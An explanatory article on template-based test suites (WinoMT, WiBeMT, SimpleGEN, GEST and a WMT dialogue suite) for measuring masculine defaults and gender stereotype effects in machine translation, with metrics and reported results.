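# Template-based test suites for measuring gender stereotype effects in machine translation

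## What is a stereotype effect in machine translation, and why test for it with templates?

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another, either by dedicated translation programs or by large language models, the general text-generating systems behind chatbots. Languages differ in how much they mark gender, so a system often has to choose a gender for a person when the source text leaves it open. A stereotype effect is the change in that gender when only a stereotyped cue in the source changes. For example, if a character speaks "gently" rather than "suavely", the adjective describing the character may change from masculine to feminine in the translation. Researchers look for such effects with test suites, which are sets of source texts that examine one behaviour of translation systems and come with their own scoring method. Many of these suites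 consist of near-identical sentences generated from templates, which are fixed sentence frames with slots for words from a list.

### Why a system has to choose

"I am happy" has two French translations, "Je suis heureux" for a man and "Je suis heureuse" for a woman. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024), in *WMT24 Test Suite*, give it as a typical example of a sentence where a gender error can easily occur. French has grammatical gender, which means that every noun is masculine or feminine and the words around it change form to match. The gender is arbitrary for an object such as a table, but for people it normally follows the person's own gender, so an adjective has to match the person it describes. This matching is called gender agreement. English "happy" stays the same whoever is speaking. A translator who knows the speaker can easily pick the right French ending, but a system has only the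 text and must choose an ending even when the text does not reveal the speaker's gender.

How often this happens depends on the language pair. In Spanish, Czech and Icelandic, as in French, nouns, verbs and adjectives may all have to agree with the person's gender. English marks gender mainly on pronouns (he, she) and a few nouns such as waiter and waitress, which is why *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2025) calls it a notional gender language. Other languages do not mark gender even on pronouns. Turkish "o" and Finnish "hän" can each mean "he" or "she" (*Translate With Care*, 2025). Basque works the same way, though *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) notes that Basque speakers still convey gender through first names and words like "izeba" (aunt). A translation system therefore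 has to choose the gender of adjectives when translating from English into Spanish, and between "he" and "she" when translating from Turkish into English.

A translator does not always have to choose a gender. Some adjectives have one form for both genders, such as Spanish "fuerte" (strong), and a translator can often rephrase, for example by translating "fit" as "en forma", which works for anyone. Czech and Icelandic also have a neuter gender, but speakers do not usually use it for people. A gender-neutral translation is one that avoids marking the person as masculine or feminine.

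Whether a gendered form is wrong depends on the whole text. If the next sentence refers to the happy speaker as "she", then "heureux" is a mistake, and researchers call the case gender-determined. If nothing in the text indicates the speaker's gender, the case is gender-ambiguous and neither French form is an error on its own. Bias can then show only as a skew toward one gender across many sentences, as Murillo and colleagues point out for translation from Basque and Turkish.

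### Three behaviours behind one output

If a system translates "farmer" into Italian as "il contadino", the masculine form, at least three behaviours could explain it.

A system may translate "farmer" with a masculine form for one of three reasons. It may have a masculine default, which means it tends to choose masculine forms when the source gives no gender, whatever the stereotype. It may show a stereotype effect, choosing the masculine form because farming has a masculine image, in which case it would have made a nurse in the same sentence feminine. Or it may fail to use stated gender, choosing the masculine form even though the English text has already called the farmer "she".

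A masculine default and a stereotype effect can occur together or separately. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) show two Italian translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025. The source sentences come from WinoMT, a test set that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. In one, a farmer whom the English calls "she" becomes the masculine "il contadino". In the other, a housekeeper whom the English calls "he" becomes the feminine "la governante". Either a masculine default or a stereotype could explain the farmer error, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. The housekeeper error is more informative, because a masculine default would have produced the correct gender.

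*Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) studied commercial translation systems between Turkish and English. The systems assumed a man for occupations that men and women hold equally and for adjectives that carry no stereotype. When the context was not neutral, stereotypes regularly affected the same systems' translations.

The distinction matters for repairing a system. A default affects every woman in an ambiguous text about equally, while a stereotype effect depends on how the text describes each person. Ignoring a stated "she" is a plain mistranslation, and a developer could fix it without changing the default or the stereotype effect.

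### Changing one element at a time

Four short sentences show how a test can separate the three. Dawkins and colleagues (2024) use the first three sentences in a test suite of literary dialogue. The fourth adds a stated gender to the same frame. The Czech for "courageous" is "statečný" in the masculine and "statečná" in the feminine. The table gives the expected outputs of three imaginary systems, all with a masculine default.

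| Source sentence | Default only | Default and stereotype effect | Default and stated gender ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think I'm courageous," I said. | statečný | statečný | statečný |
| "I think I'm courageous," I said suavely. | statečný | statečný | statečný |
| "I think I'm courageous," I said gently. | statečný | statečná | statečný |
| "I think I'm courageous," she said. | statečná | statečná | statečný |

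All three systems give the masculine form when the speaker talks suavely, but that output alone is not evidence of stereotyping. The sentence with "gently" exposes the stereotype effect because only the adverb has changed, and the adverb does not determine the speaker's gender. The plain sentence is the baseline. Without it, a researcher would see that the two adverbs lead to different results, but not which of them changed the translation or by how much. The sentence with "she" tests whether the system uses gender information when the source provides it.

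A fifth sentence would combine the tests: "I think I'm courageous," she said suavely. The stated gender contradicts the stereotype, so the case is anti-stereotypical. Replacing "suavely" with "gently" would make it pro-stereotypical. If a system handles "she said" correctly but fails on "she said suavely", a stereotype has overridden information in the text.

A minimal pair is two source texts that differ in only one element, like the sentences with "suavely" and "gently". Manna and colleagues illustrate the idea with two English sentences in which an analyst consults a librarian "because she knows a lot about books" or "because he knows a lot about books". A correct Italian translation must use "la bibliotecaria" in the first and "il bibliotecario" in the second. A system that always makes librarians feminine gets the first right, and a researcher who looked only at that sentence would wrongly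 credit the system with using the pronoun.

A single set of four sentences still proves little, since there could be something odd about "courageous" or "gently". A template makes it possible to test many more words. The one here has slots for an adjective and an adverb, so 100 adjectives and 20 adverbs yield 2,000 sentences, plus 100 with no adverb. A researcher can then compare the share of masculine forms across whole groups. The sentences are dull and unnatural, but the wording around the slots stays the same.

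### Why found examples and quality scores are not enough

*Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that systems translate "you are beautiful" into French as the feminine "tu es belle" and "you are smart" as the masculine "tu es intelligent". This may well reflect a stereotype, but "beautiful" and "smart" differ in other ways too. One describes appearance and the other character, and French writers may use "belle" far more often than "beau" after "tu es". Such a difference is a confound, meaning a property that varies together with the cue under test and could produce the same result. An even simpler explanation for "intelligent" is that the system defaults to the masculine, which would involve no stereotype.

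Even with more real text, it is difficult to tell which features of the text affect the gender a system chooses. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, the GENDER1PERSON test suite used 1,000 Amazon product reviews with first-person writers and scored each system from -100 (every reviewer feminine) to 100 (every reviewer masculine). Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that most systems preferred the masculine, and that the choice depended largely on the product under review. Even systems with a balanced overall score favoured the masculine for some product categories and the feminine for others. This is good evidence that something in the reviews affects the choice of gender, but weaker evidence of what it is, because reviews of different products also differ in vocabulary, tone and length.

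General quality scores cover every aspect of a translation, so gender errors barely affect them. The difference between "heureux" and "heureuse" is a few letters in a text that may otherwise be excellent. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) tested this with 360 short English stories, each about one person consistently called "he" or "she". Native speakers of Arabic, Russian and Romanian read machine translations of the stories and counted the people in them. The right answer was always one, but a translation that switches gender halfway can seem to introduce a second person. In Romanian, EuroLLM 22B and Gemma 3 12B did not differ significantly on COMETQE, an automatic score that rates a translation without a human reference (85.6 and 85.4). Yet readers counted correctly in 77.8% of EuroLLM's translations and 88.1% of Gemma's.

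The automatic metrics may also be gender-biased themselves. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) tested whether they score the translation with the correct gender higher when the source makes the gender clear. Most made more errors when the source mentioned a woman than when it mentioned a man, so a developer who used one of them to look for gender errors would get biased results.

Human judgments of overall quality also miss gender stereotype effects. In the English-to-Russian results that Kocmi and colleagues compiled, CommandA-WMT ranked sixth in the human evaluation but 34th on GENDER1PERSON, while Yolu ranked eleventh in the human evaluation and second on gender. A judge who sees one masculine reviewer has no reason to object, because the imbalance appears only across the thousand reviewers.

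Even an accuracy score for gender alone can fail to separate the three behaviours. Manna and colleagues tested Llama 2, an older open language model, on English-to-Italian sentences that state a profession and a pronoun. It gave the correct gender for 80.8% of the men and 23.3% of the women. When they replaced the pronouns with "they" to remove the stated gender, 85.3% of the gendered translations were masculine. A system that ignored the pronoun and produced masculine translations at that rate would score about 85% on men and 15% on women. The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures count translations with no detectable gender as errors, while the "they" figure excludes them. Still, it suggests that most of the model's apparent accuracy on men did not depend on the pronoun. When the researchers required both translations in a he/she pair to be correct, the model scored 13.1%.

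### Test suites at the Conference on Machine Translation

Many of the test suites in this field test systems entered in the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT because it was a workshop for its first decade. Its central event is a shared task in which teams translate the same texts and the organisers compare the results. A subtask for test suites runs alongside it, with a procedure that dates from 2018.

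A test suite's provider, typically a small research group, writes the source texts and decides how to score the translations, but does not run the translation systems. In the 2026 round, WMT (2026) asked providers to submit their texts by 4 June. The organisers mixed these with the other test texts and sent the combined set to the system developers two weeks later. Developers had until early July to return their translations, and in mid-July the organisers sent each provider the translations of its own texts. Providers then scored the translations and wrote papers for the conference in October. Reference translations were optional, which suits gender tests because an ambiguous sentence has no single correct translation to compare with.

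The organisers do this because translation has become good enough for ordinary test sets to miss serious flaws, which get "hidden in the average". The task attracts test suite providers because it gives them many systems to test. In 2025 it evaluated 60 systems, 36 from participants and 24 that the organisers added from language models and online services. Few research groups could assemble such a collection alone.

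Because each provider does its own scoring, results from one suite do not convert into results from another. WMT (2025) described the subtask as an "unshared task", in which everyone does something different but related. Kocmi and colleagues print the rankings from several suites side by side but advise readers to treat the comparison with caution, since the suites differ in size and method. A provider can also choose a poor measure, and nobody can overrule that choice before the paper goes to review.

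Gender has been a recurring subject. The dialogue suite with "suavely" and "gently" went through this process in 2024, and GENDER1PERSON did in 2025. Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists eight test suite papers for 2026, including one by Yusuf Öztop on occupational gender bias and male default in translation from Turkish into English.

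## How did earlier test sets separate stereotype from context?

Test sets for gender in translation existed well before the dialogue suite of 2024, and most used occupations as the stereotyped cue. Occupations are convenient because labour statistics show which jobs men or women dominate, and many languages have a masculine and a feminine word for each job. It is hard to tell, however, whether a system chose "la enfermera" because of the word "nurse" or because of something else in the sentence.

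### Two occupations and one pronoun

WinoMT, which Stanovsky and colleagues published in 2019, has 3,888 English sentences. Most mention two people by occupation, and each has a pronoun that refers to one person. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," "she" is the developer, so a Spanish translation should use the feminine "desarrolladora". The sentence does not give the designer's gender, and WinoMT does not score how a system translates "designer".

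WinoMT combines two 2018 collections, Winogender (720 sentences) and WinoBias (3,168 sentences), both originally written for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Stanovsky and colleagues saw that translation into a gendered language involves the same task, because a system has to connect "she" with "the developer" before it can choose the right form of "developer". People agree on whom the pronouns refer to about 95% of the time.

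In WinoMT, the pronoun is masculine in 1,826 sentences, feminine in 1,822 and neutral in 240. The stereotypes come from WinoBias. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), Zhao and colleagues took 40 occupations from US Department of Labor statistics and treated a job as stereotypically female if women dominate it. They wrote each sentence once with a masculine pronoun and once with a feminine one. "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" is pro-stereotypical, and the same sentence with "she" is anti-stereotypical. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that WinoMT has 1,584 sentences of each kind and 720 that are neither.

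To score a translation, a program finds the word that corresponds to the occupation, reads its grammatical gender and compares it with the pronoun. This yields three numbers for each system:

- Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the translated occupation has the gender of the pronoun.
- The gender gap (ΔG) is the system's F1 score on men minus its F1 score on women. F1 is the harmonic mean of two percentages. For men, these are the share of men whom the system made masculine and the share of its masculine translations that were really about men.
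- The stereotype gap (ΔS) is the system's score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus its score on anti-stereotypical ones.

A system that followed only the pronoun would have a stereotype gap of zero. So would a system that always chose the masculine form, because half the people in each group are men. A consistent positive gap therefore means that the occupation influenced the system's choice of gender.

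Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems and two academic ones, with eight target languages in all. Every system did better on pro-stereotypical sentences in every language they tried. These are some of the commercial results from 2019:

| System and target language | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
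| Google Translate, French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Amazon Translate, Hebrew | 50.5 | 10.3 | 47.3 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0 | 49.4 | 5.3 |

Microsoft's German output had no gender gap but a large stereotype gap. Its errors on men and women balanced out, so comparing only the two genders would have missed the problem. SYSTRAN's Arabic output had a large gender gap and a small stereotype gap. It was so much worse on women than on men that it must have chosen the masculine most of the time, so the occupation could make little difference. Its small stereotype gap is therefore not good evidence that it had learned fewer stereotypes.

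Papers also define the stereotype gap differently. The original uses the difference in F1, while *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) uses the difference in accuracy. The choice can change the result when the scoring program fails to read some genders. Suppose the pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences each include 100 men and 100 women, and the program cannot read the gender of 20 of each. If a system gets the other 80 of each right in the pro-stereotypical sentences, but gets 40 right and 40 wrong in the anti-stereotypical ones, the gap is 40 points in accuracy and 44.4 in F1. Small differences between papers may therefore come from the formula.

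### WinoMT on the systems of 2020

Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, ran WinoMT on the systems at that year's conference that translated into Czech, German, Polish or Russian. They describe the stereotype gap as a difference in accuracy in their results table but as a difference in F1 in their text. Whichever measure they used, every system had a positive gap, from 4.3 to 35.1 points.

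The best accuracy in 2020 was 83.6%, from a Czech system called CUNI-DocTransformer. Its developers had trained it on whole documents instead of single sentences, which may have helped it connect pronouns with people. Its gender gap was only 2.2 points, but its stereotype gap was 22.7 points, meaning it made far more errors when the pronoun contradicted the stereotype. The Russian scores were all below 50%, but they are hard to interpret because the scoring program could not find a gender for about 13% of the occupations and counted those as errors.

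Systems with better general quality, measured by BLEU (an automatic score for overlap with a human translation), tended to have higher gender accuracy (a correlation of 0.66) and somewhat larger stereotype gaps. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that better systems make fewer errors but rely more on stereotypes. That may be right, but a masculine default could produce part of the same pattern. The weakest Polish system, zlabs-nlp, had a gender gap of 50.3 points and a stereotype gap of 4.3. If a better system defaults to masculine forms less often than a weaker one, its stereotype gap can be larger even if both have learned the same associations.

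The Polish results also show a problem with the target language. The researchers found no feminine form in a major Polish dictionary for 16 of the words in WinoMT, including "mechanic", "driver", "plumber" and "surgeon". A translator can still mark a woman by adding "pani" (Mrs) before the masculine noun, but the systems got the feminine right in only 1.5% of translations of such words. Men dominate several of these jobs, so part of the Polish stereotype gap may come from a lack of common feminine words.

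### Right answers for the wrong reason

Llama 2's results showed that a system can get the gender right without using the pronoun. Manna and colleagues introduced the stricter score for he/she pairs in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), and other systems also do badly on it. In English-to-Italian results that Manna and colleagues compiled in 2026, TowerInstruct, an open model tuned for translation, reached 58.6% accuracy but got only 36.7% of pairs right. OPUS-MT, an older and smaller system, reached 42.6% accuracy but got only 6.1% of pairs right.

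Of the pairs that OPUS-MT got right, 82.3% involved jobs with a female stereotype. A masculine default could explain this, because in those jobs the default and the stereotype favor different genders and the pronoun can decide between them, while in jobs with a male stereotype both favor the masculine. Llama 2 and TowerBase, the models from which TowerInstruct descends, never translated "mechanic" with the Italian feminine "la meccanica".

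Even a correct pair does not prove that the system worked out whom the pronoun refers to. WinoMT scores only one of the two people, so a system could do well by giving everyone in the sentence the pronoun's gender. In the example about the design, such a system would make the designer a woman as well. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, tested for this by scoring the other person too. They took systems that translate into German and Spanish and trained them further on 388 short sentences such as "the trainer finished her work". WinoMT accuracy rose from 60.1% to 82.3% in German and from 49.6% to 66.3% in Spanish. But the share of sentences in which the other person also took the pronoun's gender rose by 27.4 percentage points in German and 29.7 in Spanish.

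The other person was translated with the pronoun's gender more often than the person it referred to. *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2023) found a similar pattern, with a difference of about 5%, for every debiasing method it compared. Saunders and colleagues reduced this problem by training on sentences with two people of different genders and marking the correct gender with a tag. Accuracy reached 77.4% in German and 80.6% in Spanish, with little effect on the translation of the other person. However, the tag also appeared in the test sentences, so these systems no longer had to determine whom the pronoun referred to.

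### Adding adjectives and verbs

Stanovsky and colleagues also tried to offset one stereotype with another. They added "handsome" before occupations held by men and "pretty" before those held by women, then ran the sentences through Google Translate again. Accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. In one sentence, the translation for a female baker changed from "el panadero" to "la panadera bonita". The researchers took the improvement as a further sign of bias, since "pretty" seemed to make a feminine translation more likely. But they did not try "handsome" before women's occupations, so the experiment could not show whether the choice of adjective mattered.

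Troles and Schmid (2021) supplied the missing comparison in *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. Their test set, WiBeMT, combines each of the 3,168 WinoBias sentences with each of 20 adjectives, ten stereotypically feminine and ten stereotypically masculine, to make 63,360 sentences. It also includes the original sentences as a baseline and 4,158 new sentences that test verbs, bringing the total to 70,686.

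They chose the words by computer. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The similarity of two words with lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

Troles and Schmid subtracted each word's similarity to "she" from its similarity to "he", so a negative score means a feminine association. They repeated this with longer lists of gendered words such as "uncle" and "mother", did both calculations in four sets of embeddings, then rescaled the eight results and added them up. As a check, they scored occupations the same way and found that the scores correlated strongly with the percentage of women in each job.

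They then picked the most extreme of 4,762 adjectives that could sensibly describe a worker. The feminine list includes "sassy", "bubbly", "blonde" and "married", and the masculine list "suave", "grizzled", "arrogant" and "eminent". This is more systematic than choosing "handsome" and "pretty" by intuition, but the lists also differ in how flattering the words are and how often they describe looks.

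DeepL, Microsoft Translator and Google Translate translated the set into German in July 2020. The table gives the share of gendered translations that were feminine. About half of the people are women, so a perfect system would score close to 50% in every column.

| System | No adjective | Masculine adjective | Feminine adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 41.7% | 44.6% | 49.5% |
| Microsoft Translator | 35.8% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
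| Google Translate | 33.2% | 37.9% | 40.1% |

Feminine adjectives led to more feminine translations, as Troles and Schmid expected. To their surprise, masculine adjectives did too. With Google Translate, a feminine adjective added 6.9 points and a masculine one added 4.7, so only 2.2 points depended on the kind of adjective. This weakens the evidence from the experiment with "handsome" and "pretty". Troles and Schmid think either word, placed before every occupation, would very likely have raised accuracy. In sentences about women, feminine adjectives raised accuracy by 12 or 13 points and masculine ones by 6 to 10. In sentences about men, accuracy fell by 5 points at most. They found no explanation for this.

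The difference between masculine and feminine adjectives was still statistically significant for all three systems. Troles and Schmid used chi-squared tests, which estimate how likely a difference this large would be if the adjective had no effect. For DeepL the statistic was 147.6, which is very large for a difference of 4.9 points because the comparison covers about 60,000 translations. The test treats these translations as independent, but the same sentences recur with each adjective, so it overstates the certainty.

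Part of the difference could also come from which translations were excluded. The percentages leave out translations that Troles and Schmid classified as wrong or inconclusive, and these were much more common with masculine adjectives. Microsoft Translator produced 6,057 of them with masculine adjectives and 1,287 with feminine ones, out of 31,680 each. Google Translate produced 4,398 and 1,300. If the excluded sentences were unusual in some way, the sentences left in the two groups are no longer comparable. DeepL provides the strongest evidence of a real stereotype effect, because it had few such failures in either group (869 and 652) and still showed the largest difference.

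The verb sentences have no pronoun, so they are gender-ambiguous. They combine 99 occupations with 42 verbs in frames such as "The X dances in the club" and "The X boasts about the new car". Feminine translations were rare. DeepL produced them for 11.9% of sentences containing verbs with a feminine association and 6.6% of those containing verbs with a masculine one. The rates were 7.5% and 5.2% for Microsoft Translator, and 6.0% and 5.4% for Google Translate, where the difference was not significant. The occupation mattered far more than the verb. Every system produced feminine translations less than 2% of the time for occupations with a masculine or neutral association, whatever the verb, compared with 17.6% to 25.1% for occupations with a feminine association. The rest of the sentence changes along with the verb, so other words, such as "club" or "car", might explain part of even the DeepL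 result.

### Removing the pronoun puzzle

When a system makes the developer in the WinoMT example masculine, a stereotype may have overridden the pronoun, or the system may have linked "she" to the designer. Random linking errors would not create a stereotype gap, because they would affect both versions of a sentence equally. But they would lower accuracy, and a stereotype can itself cause a linking error, for example when a system links "she" to the nurse instead of the doctor. A failure on WinoMT therefore does not show whether the system linked the pronoun to the wrong person or linked it correctly and still chose the wrong form. The pronoun is easier to link in some sentences than in others. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives the WinoBias example "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient",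 where grammar alone identifies "him".

The simplest solution is to use sentences that mention only one person. Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues (2021) did this in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, with a test set called SimpleGEN. In one of its sentences, "That physician is a funny lady!", "lady" can only describe the physician, so translating "physician" as masculine is a mistake. Four commercial English-to-Spanish systems all made it, writing "médico".

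SimpleGEN fills a set of templates with 18 occupations, 11 stereotypically male and 7 stereotypically female. Each occupation appears in 74 sentences about men and 74 about women, which gives 1,332 pro-stereotypical and 1,332 anti-stereotypical sentences. The researchers trained their own systems and measured how often each gave the occupation the right gender. Their standard models had these scores:

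| Person in the sentence | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a stereotypically male job | 88.2% | 74.2% |
| Woman in a stereotypically female job | 69.4% | 57.5% |
| Man in a stereotypically female job | 48.1% | 52.3% |
| Woman in a stereotypically male job | 41.7% | 31.6% |

Women had lower scores than men even when the job matched the stereotype, which suggests a masculine default. Scores fell for both when the job did not match, which suggests a stereotype effect on top of that default. The gap between women and men remained even when the system did not have to work out whom a pronoun referred to, and this is good evidence that misread pronouns cannot account for all of it.

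Renduchintala and colleagues built the set to test how making a translation system faster affects its handling of gender. With several shortcuts combined, the German system took about 80% less time and its BLEU score fell only from 27.2 to 24.7, but its accuracy on women in stereotypically male jobs fell from 31.6% to 14.8%.

SimpleGEN's sentences are slightly more ambiguous than its designers intended. One template produces "The mechanic screamed when she saw the mouse", and another produces "The mechanic drove fast and she was on time". Most readers would take "she" to be the mechanic, but it could refer to someone else. A translation that makes the mechanic masculine could therefore reflect that other reading rather than a stereotype.

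Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, used linguistic theory to close this loophole. In their example "My nurse is a good father", the verb "is" equates the nurse with the father, so the nurse must be a man. For sentences with pronouns, such as "He is a nanny who can inspire himself", they relied on binding theory, which describes when grammar requires or forbids a pronoun to refer to someone in the same sentence. They wrote a grammar of 82 rules that generates only sentences that make the person's gender unambiguous. Its largest version produces about 1.8 million sentences, for translation into 20 languages.

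No system scored above 74% in any language. The strongest overall was the larger of two versions of M2M-100, a multilingual model, which scored from 44% in Urdu to 74% in Portuguese. Its accuracy dropped when the stated gender contradicted the occupation's stereotype, and the drop was greater for women than for men in all 20 languages. In German, it was 31 points for women and 13 for men.

The grammar also lets researchers vary other parts of the sentence. Renduchintala and Williams found that putting the gendered word before the occupation made no noticeable difference, though they had expected it to help because systems write translations from left to right. Stereotyped adjectives did affect accuracy. Systems were more likely to get a nanny's gender right when the sentence called her "my sexy sister" than when it called her "my logical sister", although "sister" specifies her gender in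 both cases.

This design cannot rule out the possibility that systems avoid rare words. In most of these languages, people have written about male carpenters far more than female ones, so the feminine noun is rarer in training data and a system may fail to produce it even after correctly identifying the carpenter as a woman. Renduchintala and Williams tried to address this problem with invented occupations such as "nurson", "plumbervist" and "farper". Systems still did better with men than with women, which supports a general masculine default but doesn't explain why real occupations differ from one another. Some of the invented words also contain most of a real occupation's name, so they may still carry stereotypes.

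A test containing only sentences that specify gender cannot show what a system does when gender is left open, which is where most defaults and stereotypes would operate in ordinary use. Renduchintala and Williams justify using only such sentences by saying that errors on them are inexcusable, whereas a guess about a nurse whose gender is unknown might be acceptable. They describe WinoMT as a test of such guesses, which is not really accurate, since its pronouns do settle the gender for a careful reader.

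### Stereotypes that are not about jobs

A system might show no gender bias when translating "nurse" and "mechanic" and still default to feminine forms for people described as emotional. In *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders*, Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues (2023) argued that tests with occupations reveal little about other stereotypes, and that tests which mix many stereotypes do not show which ones a system has learned. Their dataset, GEST, covers 16 separate stereotypes, seven about women (for example, that they are beautiful, or neat and diligent) and nine about men (for example, that they are leaders, or rational).

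The researchers drew up the list of stereotypes with five gender experts, starting from more than 100 in the literature. Five professional translators then wrote English sentences for each stereotype. Each sentence had to be gender-neutral in English but force a choice of gender in Slovak, and that choice had to relate to the stereotype. For example, "I am emotional" becomes "Som emotívny" for a man and "Som emotívna" for a woman. After other annotators checked the sentences, 3,565 remained, all gender-ambiguous and in the first person. They work for nine Slavic languages.

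GEST has separate scores for stereotyping and for a masculine default. If p_m is the average share of masculine translations for the male stereotypes, and p_f the average share for the female ones, then:

- stereotype rate: f_s = p_m − p_f
- global masculine rate: f_m = (p_m + p_f) / 2

Pikuliak and colleagues tested Amazon Translate, DeepL, Google Translate and the open model NLLB-200 in 32 combinations of system and language. On average, 86% of translations were masculine for male stereotypes and 70% for female ones, giving a stereotype rate of 0.16 and a masculine rate of 0.78. The stereotype rate was positive in every combination.

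The masculine rate, f_m, limits the stereotype rate, f_s. When f_m is above 0.5, f_s cannot be greater than 2(1 − f_m), so a system that chooses the masculine 90% of the time cannot have a stereotype rate above 0.2. Amazon Translate was mostly in that range, so its low stereotype rates are weak evidence of what it has learned. Pikuliak and colleagues advise comparing stereotype rates only between systems with similar masculine rates. The same rule is sensible for WinoMT's stereotype gap.

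The results for single stereotypes were consistent. Sentences about beauty were the most feminine of the 16 groups in 31 of the 32 combinations, while those about leadership and professionalism were the most masculine. The researchers had listed "sexual" as a stereotype about men, but systems tended to make sentences in that group feminine, perhaps because so much text sexualises women.

Occupational stereotypes may be a better guide to other gender stereotypes than critics suggest. When Pikuliak and colleagues tested 11 English language models that fill in missing words, the models' GEST scores correlated at 0.95 with their WinoBias scores. The sample was small and the models were not translation systems, but the correlation suggests that the two test sets measure related associations.

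GEST's weakness is that its sentences differ in many ways at once. A system may respond to a single word or topic rather than to what the sentence says about the person. Pikuliak and colleagues looked at 166 sentences that express male stereotypes but contain words such as "child", "family" or "partner". Translation systems made 78% of them masculine, exactly halfway between the averages for male and female stereotypes. The topic of family apparently pulled the translations towards the feminine despite the stereotypically male meaning. Pikuliak and colleagues also mention "I did not let my emotions take over", which describes supposedly masculine self-control but is about emotions. A researcher could compare it with "I let my emotions take over" to see whether the system responds to the claim or only to the word "emotions", but GEST does not include such pairs.

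## How does one template yield both ambiguous and determined cases?

GEST contains only sentences that leave gender ambiguous, while SimpleGEN was designed so that every sentence would determine it. Neither can show whether the same stereotype affects translation in both cases. Dawkins and colleagues' 2024 dialogue suite can, because changing a word or two in its templates switches them from one case to the other.

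Each text in the suite has a quotation, which contains at least one adjective about a person, and narration, which may or may not reveal that person's gender. In their 2025 paper on the same suite, Dawkins and colleagues give a short example: "You're stubborn," I said to him. The adjective describes the listener, and "him" shows that the listener is a man, so a Spanish translation should use the masculine "terco". If "you're" becomes "I'm", the adjective describes the narrator instead. Nothing in the sentence reveals the narrator's gender, so "terca" and "terco" are equally good translations.

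Swapping "I'm" and "you're" changes whom the adjective describes. The suite also uses templates that keep the adjective with the same person but change how the narration refers to that person, for example by replacing "she" with "they" or "I". The templates fall into three families, which vary the manner of speaking, the description of the characters and the structure of the conversation. All three use the same 350 adjectives.

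### Manner of speaking

The "suavely" and "gently" sentences use the simplest template in the suite, "I think I'm A," I said [adverb], where A is an adjective. Each of 130 adjectives appears once without an adverb, three times with a masculine adverb and three times with a feminine one. Of the resulting 910 sentences, 130 are the baseline, 390 have a masculine adverb and 390 have a feminine one.

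All 910 sentences are gender-ambiguous because the speaker is always "I". Nobody else appears, so no second person's gender can influence the translation. This family has no determined version. A researcher could add one by writing "he said gently" and "she said gently", which would add 1,820 sentences. Without them, the suite can show that an adverb affects a system's guess, but not that it can override a stated gender.

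### Stereotyped characters

The second family does have determined cases. Its characters each get an adjective and an occupation with the same stereotype, such as "pretty nurse" or "strong doctor". There are 22 characters with a female stereotype and 22 with a male one, and every scene contains one of each. In the single-speaker template, one character smiles and then says something to the other. The quotation contains "I'm" or "you're", and the narration calls the speaker "he", "she" or "they". Suppose that the pretty nurse is speaking to the tough engineer:

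| Quotation | Narration | Person described | Gender of that person | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think I'm awkward" | she said | nurse | woman | 176 |
| "I think I'm awkward" | he said | nurse | man | 176 |
| "I think I'm awkward" | they said | nurse | not stated | 176 |
| "I think you're awkward" | she said | engineer | not stated | 176 |
| "I think you're awkward" | he said | engineer | not stated | 176 |
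| "I think you're awkward" | they said | engineer | not stated | 176 |

The counts cover all the scenes, including those without a nurse. There are 22 pairs of characters, and either member of a pair can be the speaker. With two options for the quotation and three for the narration, this gives 22 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 264 base templates. Dawkins and colleagues filled each template with four adjectives in turn, producing 1,056 sentences, of which 352 are determined and 704 ambiguous.

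Half of the determined sentences are pro-stereotypical, like the one in which the nurse is "she", and half are anti-stereotypical. In "he said to the tough engineer", the pronoun cannot refer to the engineer, because English grammar does not allow "he" and "the engineer" to be the same person. In principle it could refer to a third person, but the scene does not mention one.

Only the speaker's gender is ever stated, and most of the ambiguous adjectives describe the listener. Comparing all 352 determined sentences with all 704 ambiguous ones would therefore vary both whether the gender is stated and whom the adjective describes. To translate an adjective that describes the listener, a system has to connect "you" with a character who appears only at the end of the sentence. In 352 of these sentences, the speaker's gender is also stated, which might influence the gender the system chooses for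 the listener. It is fairer to compare the 352 sentences with "I'm" and "he" or "she" to the 176 with "I'm" and "they", as Dawkins and colleagues do in their 2025 paper.

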